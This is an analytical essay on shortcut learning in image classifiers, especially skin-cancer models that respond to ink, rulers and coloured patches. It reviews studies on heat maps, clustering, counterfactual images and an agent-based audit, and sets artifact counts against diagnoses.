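The premise about test images is the most open to doubt. Casper knew of no study that compared heat maps with simply looking at examples, and some shortcuts, such as the slight pinkness that DeGrave's team found, would be hard to spot just by looking.

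### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Researchers can plant a fault in a model to test whether people recognise it without being told. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images of a single class by adding a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, then trained networks on the resulting data.

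To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images it did not assign to that class, added the signal, and measured how often the verdict switched:

*S* = P( *f*(*x* with the signal) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c* )

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction for image *x*, and *c* is the altered class. The researchers counted a network as relying on the signal if *S* was above 0.85, and as normal if *S* was below 0.1 for every signal and class. So even in a study of heat maps, they used an intervention experiment to establish whether a network relied on the signal.

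They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for maps made from plain pixel derivatives, the kind the Heidelberg group used. All the test images had the tag.

| | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
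| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they highlighted it almost as clearly when the network ignored it. For dogs, the maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, were closer to the ideal than those from the network that used it. None of the four heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

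An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps for clean images, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. I find this evidence hard to use. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ, but we can't interpret that difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

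The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Not warned: normal classifier | Not warned: classifier with shortcut | Warned: normal classifier | Warned: classifier with shortcut |
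|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had not been warned never clearly rejected the faulty classifier, whichever tool they had. Among those who had been warned, only the group with concept scores clearly rejected it. This supports the premise that a person must recognise the fault, and suggests that people often do not recognise it.

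But the bottom row counts somewhat against Casper's view. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a 4, while unwarned people with heat maps gave it a 3, so the maps made them a little warier. This isn't a fair test of searching through examples, since the participants couldn't explore a whole test set. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large user study in which heat maps helped people no more than similar training images did. The participants were also looking at pictures of dogs, and a dermatologist looking at skin would know much better what should matter.

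Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to this study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They considered its similarity measures very difficult to interpret, and replaced the human with a second network that predicted from an explanation whether the model behind it used a planted artifact. For each artifact they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test. On pictures of simple shapes, the second network's predictions from heat maps were correct 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, against the 50% expected from guessing.

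The maps therefore contained information that Cardozo and colleagues say is often imperceptible to human users, so a person may not have to recognise the shortcut. But the second network had learned from 70 models with the artifact it was looking for, so this result does not show that it could find a shortcut nobody suspects.

### Watermarks that light up regardless

Heat maps that mark a tag the network ignores may reflect the picture more than the network. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three training sets. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

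The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 92% on pictures with the same imbalance, but fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the evenly watermarked set scored about 89% on both test sets.

The researchers then applied five heat-map methods to the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and calculated

*R* = (average importance inside the watermark area) / (average importance over the whole picture)

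*R* was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever set the network had been trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in *R*. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training, rather than appearing equally often in both classes, explained only 2% or 3%. The importance attributed to the watermark was highest for networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar-looking pictures.

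In another test, they reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them about as well. But for at least some of the networks, adding the watermark now lowered the importance that three of the five methods assigned to its area. Those methods' scores apparently depended on the size of the numbers.

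A purple ink line on skin has sharp edges and strong contrast, so it could appear bright on a saliency map even if the classifier didn't use it. Ink is also darker than the surrounding skin, so a method that follows the brightness of the image might make it look less important than it is. How bright the line appears on the map therefore doesn't show whether the classifier relies on ink.

A network could also use ink without treating it as a sign of melanoma. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may need to detect a watermark to subtract it from the object underneath. A skin classifier might do the same with ink that crosses a mole, in which case training it to ignore the ink could make its classifications worse.

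The Heidelberg maps used plain derivatives. Clark and colleagues did not test this method, but Adebayo and colleagues did, and found that it highlighted a tag the network did not use. The ink in the Heidelberg maps was bright for some nevi and not others, which is some evidence of a direct response to ink, since one might expect a mere response to edges to be more uniform. But without maps from a network known to ignore ink, it is hard to tell how much of the brightness came from the ink's appearance. The maps are therefore weaker evidence of a direct response than they appear to be, and the case for one depends more on the check with digital ink.

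Clark and colleagues used one ordinary type of network and left every method on its default settings, so other combinations of network and settings might do better. All five methods also gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had predicted the class during training than when it had been equally common in both classes. A single map could not show such a small difference, but an average over thousands might.

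### Trouble with heat maps on skin images

Bissoto and colleagues in the Campinas group ran into a more basic problem in 2020, when they considered three kinds of visualisation to find out what their networks were using. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel-derivative method, failed because their network's architecture was too complex. Grad-CAM, which measures importance in a late layer where the picture has shrunk to a small grid, gave maps so coarse that a thin ruler mark and the skin beside it can easily fall in the same blob.

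The researchers also doubted methods that hide or blur part of an image and measure how the network's output changes. The network had only two possible answers, so blurring might change nothing, while a patch of solid colour could make the output unreliable because the training images contained no such patches. They compared images by their features instead.

These were difficulties with particular methods on one network, and other groups did get usable maps from skin classifiers. But the Campinas researchers had good reason to want a heat map, because their experiment had produced a result they could not explain. They also suspected that the causes might be slight differences in equipment or procedure that a human could not see. If so, even a perfect map would be little help, because the person reading it would see nothing odd in the highlighted area.

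### Looking at many maps together

Pfau's and Anders's groups summarised heat maps over whole collections of skin images. This is one reply to the sceptics, mainly to their premise that looking at test images would work just as well, because a program can sort tens of thousands of photographs and leave a person with a few groups to inspect.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method for ranking labelled segments of images, such as eyes, by their importance. The researchers added a watermark to varying shares of the training images. The method clearly signalled the watermark's influence once about 15% of the training images had it, while the networks were still using meaningful features too. All the test images had the watermark, so its appearance alone can't explain why it rose in the ranking. But the method could rank the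 watermark only if it was one of the labelled segments.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, apply a similar method to sound. Their program collects the concepts that recur in a classifier's explanations and gives them to people to check. It reliably recovered known shortcuts, such as a model's use of laughter to detect applause. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) covers five image collections, including ISIC 2019. There, the groups helped to pick out small sets of images that contained a large share of the errors, which a dermatologist could check first. For some collections and models, though, the shortcut was entangled with the legitimate signs.

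*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested heat-map clustering under much harder conditions. Most of its training sets had only 800 images, with a planted or exaggerated shortcut that few images contradicted. Clustering worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures where the shortcut was a light or dark background. When the shortcut was a watermark of varying opacity, only 20% of the images in one of the groups it found belonged there. In a task about blond hair, where the shortcut was the person's gender, clustering produced no usable groups.

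Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined most of the groups by hand. This took a lot of trial and error, and they already knew what they hoped to see. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done it.

But the clustering also found features that Delzer and Bender had not planned for. In microscope images of breast cancer tissue, they wanted it to separate images from two hospitals by colour cast. Instead it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender treated both results as a distraction and did not measure how much the networks relied on either feature. Still, finding the black bar is better evidence for the tool than its score on the planted shortcuts, because nobody was looking for it.

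### Changing the picture

A map shows only where in an image the network is responding, so a cluster or a bright patch leaves open what it is responding to. To find out, researchers can change the suspected feature and see whether the network's output changes. Anders and colleagues needed such a test to learn that one highlighted watermark hardly mattered. But the test can't start a search, because the researcher must already suspect a feature.

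Image generators can make changes that are too complicated to draw on an image with a pen. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test on networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained the networks at ten levels of association between effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken, then generated a copy of every test image with a different view. The stronger the planted association, the more often the networks changed their answers. Random alterations showed no such trend, and accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. But the researchers had chosen to vary the view, so the test shows how to confirm a suspected shortcut.

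DeGrave's team used the classifier to determine how to alter each photograph, then asked dermatologists to describe the changes. A person still had to notice what was different, but comparing two versions of a photograph is easier than guessing what is wrong with a bright patch on a heat map.

*DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures of whatever a classifier responds to most. In one classifier, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled. The researchers also had 100 online participants judge how well such pictures matched the classifier's attention. This is a useful check on the pictures but doesn't show whether people would find a shortcut they had not heard of.

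An AI agent can do much of the searching. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one that runs experiments on a model without using heat maps. It guesses what the model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and reads the model's scores. It then predicts which new images will score high or low, and starts again if those predictions are wrong.

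They tried the agent on 130 models built to favour an irrelevant attribute, such as a bird detector that gave higher scores on beaches. The agent's descriptions became more accurate over successive rounds and beat those of simpler agents. It did worse when the attribute went against expectations, as with an apron detector that preferred aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the underlying language model's assumptions affected what the agent tested. A human who only looks for familiar artifacts has much the same weakness. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so a current one would probably do better.

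The agent also found previously unreported dependencies in widely used models. CLIP, which matches images with text, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The agent made these discoveries by studying how a model handles test images, as Casper recommends, and it can examine far more of them than a person would. A person still has to judge whether a dependency is harmful.

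It tested the agent on models with two planted attributes. The agent found both attributes in four of five cases when a model needed both to give a high score, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A melanoma classifier that responds to either ink or a ruler would be like the second group, so the agent might well report the ink and miss the ruler.

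## Whether uneven training photographs explain the ink and ruler effects

The intervention tests showed that ink and scale bars change a classifier's score, but did not show why. The usual explanation is that the artifact was more common beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. The Stanford developers gave this explanation for their rulers, and the Heidelberg group suggested it for ink. The only published count of ink markings by diagnosis does not support the explanation for ink.

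### How much a ruler is worth as a clue

The value of an artifact as a clue depends on how much more common it is in malignant images than in benign ones:

odds of malignancy with the artifact = overall odds × (share of malignant images with it / share of benign images with it)

Suppose a collection has 200 malignant and 800 benign images, and rulers appear in 40% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. That is 80 images of each kind, so an image with a ruler has a 50% chance of being malignant, compared with 20% for the whole collection. Without a ruler, the chance is 14%, because 120 of the remaining 840 images are malignant.

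A network trained on these photographs could reduce its error by raising the score whenever it detected a ruler. It would gain less if the lesion already gave it the same information. For example, if doctors measure only large lesions, the network can partly get the information from the lesion's size. If the ratio is 1, a ruler on its own doesn't help the network, however often rulers appear.

### The ink count

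Winkler and colleagues counted ink markings in images from the ISIC Archive and found them beside 52 of 2,169 melanomas (2.4%) and 214 of 9,303 nevi (2.3%). Ink was therefore about 1.04 times as common beside melanomas as beside nevi. The number of inked lesions is small, so this ratio is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4.

An even split makes sense if surgeons ink whatever they are about to cut out, since many of those lesions turn out to be benign. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) reasoned similarly in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, where they trained a network to separate invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of skin. They cropped out rulers where they could but kept photographs with surgical markings. They acknowledged that doctors might outline more suspicious lesions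 more often, but thought this was probably a minor problem because every lesion in the study needed removing.

A collection that combined excised melanomas with nevi that nobody planned to remove could be much more uneven. FotoFinder's collection may have been like this, but the Heidelberg group did not count how many of the company's training images, which numbered at least 120,000, contained ink.

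The size of the ink effect roughly indicates how uneven the training photographs would have to be to explain it. Ink raised the mean score of the Heidelberg nevi from 0.16 to 0.54. If the scores were true probabilities, that would multiply the odds of melanoma by about six, so ink would have to be about six times as common beside melanomas as beside nevi. The scores may not be true probabilities, and a network can give a weak clue too much weight, but the ratio from the ISIC count is far from six.

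Winkler and colleagues also suggested that the network may give extra weight to ink only when the lesion has certain other features, which they could not identify. This would explain why ink sharply raised the scores of some nevi and hardly affected others. It would also mean that a count showing ink evenly distributed across all lesions could hide an imbalance among lesions of one type.

### Ruler counts, old and new

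The evidence of an imbalance is stronger for rulers. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, worked with 21,654 ISIC images, of which 2,282 were malignant. In what they call a very rough count, they found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. At those rates, about 23% of the images with a measure would be malignant, compared with 10.5% of all the images.

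Rieger and colleagues concluded from heat maps that their networks exploited the rulers, but heat maps alone are weak evidence. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) reported better evidence, found by accident, in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They trained the same type of network on a very similar set of ISIC images. To check a program that erases objects and fills the gap with artificial skin, they used it to erase random ovals near the edges of photographs. In a few cases (they did not report how many), the oval happened to contain ruler marks and the malignancy score dropped, as expected from the ruler count.

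This is the closest published parallel to what the Stanford developers said about their dataset, though it comes from different photographs and a different network.

In November 2026, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues published a much larger count in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, covering all 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019. They outlined ink and dark corners by hand and used a program to find rulers, correcting its output where necessary. They found ink in 621 images (2.5%), rulers in 3,445 (13.6%) and dark corners in 9,187 (36.3%). The share with ink is close to the Heidelberg figure.

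Wegley and colleagues did not break these numbers down by diagnosis, so the numbers can't be used to test the explanation. But they released the outlines under the original file names, and the diagnoses are public, so anyone could count the inked melanomas and nevi. Counting rulers would take more work, because the outlines of rulers and hairs are in the same file.

Rane and colleagues report figures by diagnosis for ISIC 2019, including a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. However, their labels covered only 260 rulers, about one for every 13 that Wegley and colleagues found. A correlation that high for such a rare object means most of the labelled rulers were beside melanomas, which may partly reflect how people searched for rulers.

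The labels came from Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describes a semi-automatic way of finding artifacts. They use a few known examples to look for the direction in a network's features that corresponds to "ruler", rank all the images along it, and have people check those near the top. This favours rulers that the network already represents clearly. Their main demonstration of how to find suspicious features used only melanoma images. If they found their first rulers that way, the labels would be biased towards rulers in melanoma images.

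Pahde and colleagues also describe ISIC 2019 as known for rulers and skin markers beside malignant lesions. The rough 2019 count supports this for rulers, but the Heidelberg count of a smaller set of ISIC images showed almost no difference for ink.

### Seven artifacts and two explanations

The Campinas group's networks could partly tell melanomas from benign lesions even with the lesion hidden. To find out why, in 2020 Bissoto and colleagues went through all the images from their 2019 experiment by hand. They recorded dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None of the seven correlated more than modestly with malignancy.

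If a classifier relies only on whether one artifact is present, its AUC is 50% plus half the difference between the artifact's frequencies in the two classes. For rulers in 13% of malignant and 5% of benign images, that is 54%. For the invented ruler in the example above, it is 65%. Both are below the 71.1% that the group's networks scored on ISIC with most of the picture covered.

Bissoto and colleagues gave two possible explanations. One is that the networks combine many weak clues. If five artifacts are independent and each is 1.3 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones, their ratios multiply to 3.7, nearly the ratio for the invented ruler. Few photographs would contain all five, but the absence of an artifact is informative too.

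The other explanation, which they thought more probable, is that the real cause is subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see, though both explanations could be true.

Later work on colour gives the second explanation some support. In the labels that Rane and colleagues used, red colour had a correlation of 0.22 with nevi, higher than the correlation between rulers and melanoma. In *From What to How*, making images redder pushed a classifier towards "not melanoma", as one would expect if it had learned from the correlation between red colour and nevi.

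Bissoto and colleagues also tested a strong imbalance. They selected training and test images so that the artifacts predicted malignancy much better than usual, but in opposite directions in the two sets. If rulers mostly accompanied malignant lesions in the training set, they mostly accompanied benign ones in the test set. A network that relied on rulers would then be systematically wrong.

The networks did very well on the training and validation images but very poorly on the test. Inception-v4 scored an AUC of 52.6%, and the smaller ResNet-18 scored 44.7%, which is worse than guessing. The same networks scored 78.5% and 72.2% on the Atlas, where the correlations had not been reversed, so they had also learned something useful about lesions.

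Giving every image the same average background raised ResNet-18's score on the reversed test to 62.4%, but Inception-v4's only to 55.8%. Hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, where replacing the background does not remove them. Training ResNet-18 to unlearn the artifacts brought its score to 51.4%, still about the same as guessing.

These results show that networks readily learn from artifacts that predict the diagnosis well. But the group had deliberately strengthened the modest correlations in the original collection, so the results don't show whether the original correlations were strong enough to have the same effect.

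### Coloured patches, where the imbalance is real

The coloured patches in the ISIC Archive were split unevenly between benign and malignant lesions without anyone exaggerating the imbalance. Researchers disagree about what the patches are. Pahde and colleagues call them band-aids, while Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts. In the images Nauta and colleagues used, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign lesions had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. The table compares these counts with the others.

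| | Malignant images with it | Benign images with it | Ratio | Chance of malignancy, overall → with the artifact | AUC from this clue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ruler | 40% | 10% | 4 | 20% → 50% | 65% |
| Ink (melanomas and nevi only) | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.04 | 18.9% → 19.5% | 50% |
| Rulers, rough count | 13% | 5% | 2.6 | 10.5% → 23% | 54% |
| Coloured patches | 0% | 46% | 0 | 11.5% → 0% | 73% |

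In this collection, every lesion with a patch is benign. The absence of a patch is also informative, since it raises the chance of malignancy from 11.5% to 19.5%.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network had learned this. They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones, leaving out any picture where the patch covered part of the lesion. They also erased the patches from benign photographs. Then they trained a second network on the same photographs with all the patches erased and repeated both tests on it.

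| | Trained on the original photographs | Trained with the patches erased |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions called malignant, no patch | 320 of 361 (88.6%) | 303 of 361 (83.9%) |
| The same lesions with a patch pasted in | 69 of 361 (19.1%) | 185 of 361 (51.2%) |
| Benign lesions with a patch called benign | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same lesions with the patch erased | 78.8% | 99.3% |

The first network missed 251 more cancers when there was a patch in the picture. The second network's training photographs contained no patches, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. Yet it missed 118 more cancers when Nauta and colleagues pasted patches in, nearly half the first network's increase. Filling the same areas with artificial skin had much less effect, so the patches were doing more than hiding useful skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches made the network's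 predictions unreliable because its training photographs had included nothing like them.

The uneven training photographs seem to explain much, but not all, of the patch effect. The exact split is uncertain, partly because the artificial skin that replaced the erased patches appeared only in benign training photographs. The second network could therefore have learned to treat it as a sign of a harmless lesion. When the researchers filled random areas of test images with artificial skin, the second network's sensitivity fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, while the first network's fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. They saw no strong bias, but the second network's larger drop suggests a slight one.

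Differences in performance can also be wrongly attributed to an imbalance. The network that Rieger and colleagues trained on all their images had an AUC of 93% on the full test set and 87% on the images without patches. This gap may not be due to the shortcut, because a network they trained without any patch images had almost the same AUCs, 93% and 88%. The lesions beside patches may be easier to recognise as benign, which is plausible if many are children's moles. Or the unfamiliar patches may themselves have lowered the melanoma scores, as they did for the second network in the table.

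Unfamiliarity could also help explain the results for Moleanalyzer pro. If ink was as rare in FotoFinder's training images as in the ISIC Archive, the network had few examples from which to learn to ignore it. The unfamiliar patches shifted scores towards benign while ink shifted them towards malignant, possibly because a purple line looks more like skin pigment than a coloured patch does. Only FotoFinder can settle this, by counting the ink in its training images and retraining the network with any imbalance removed.
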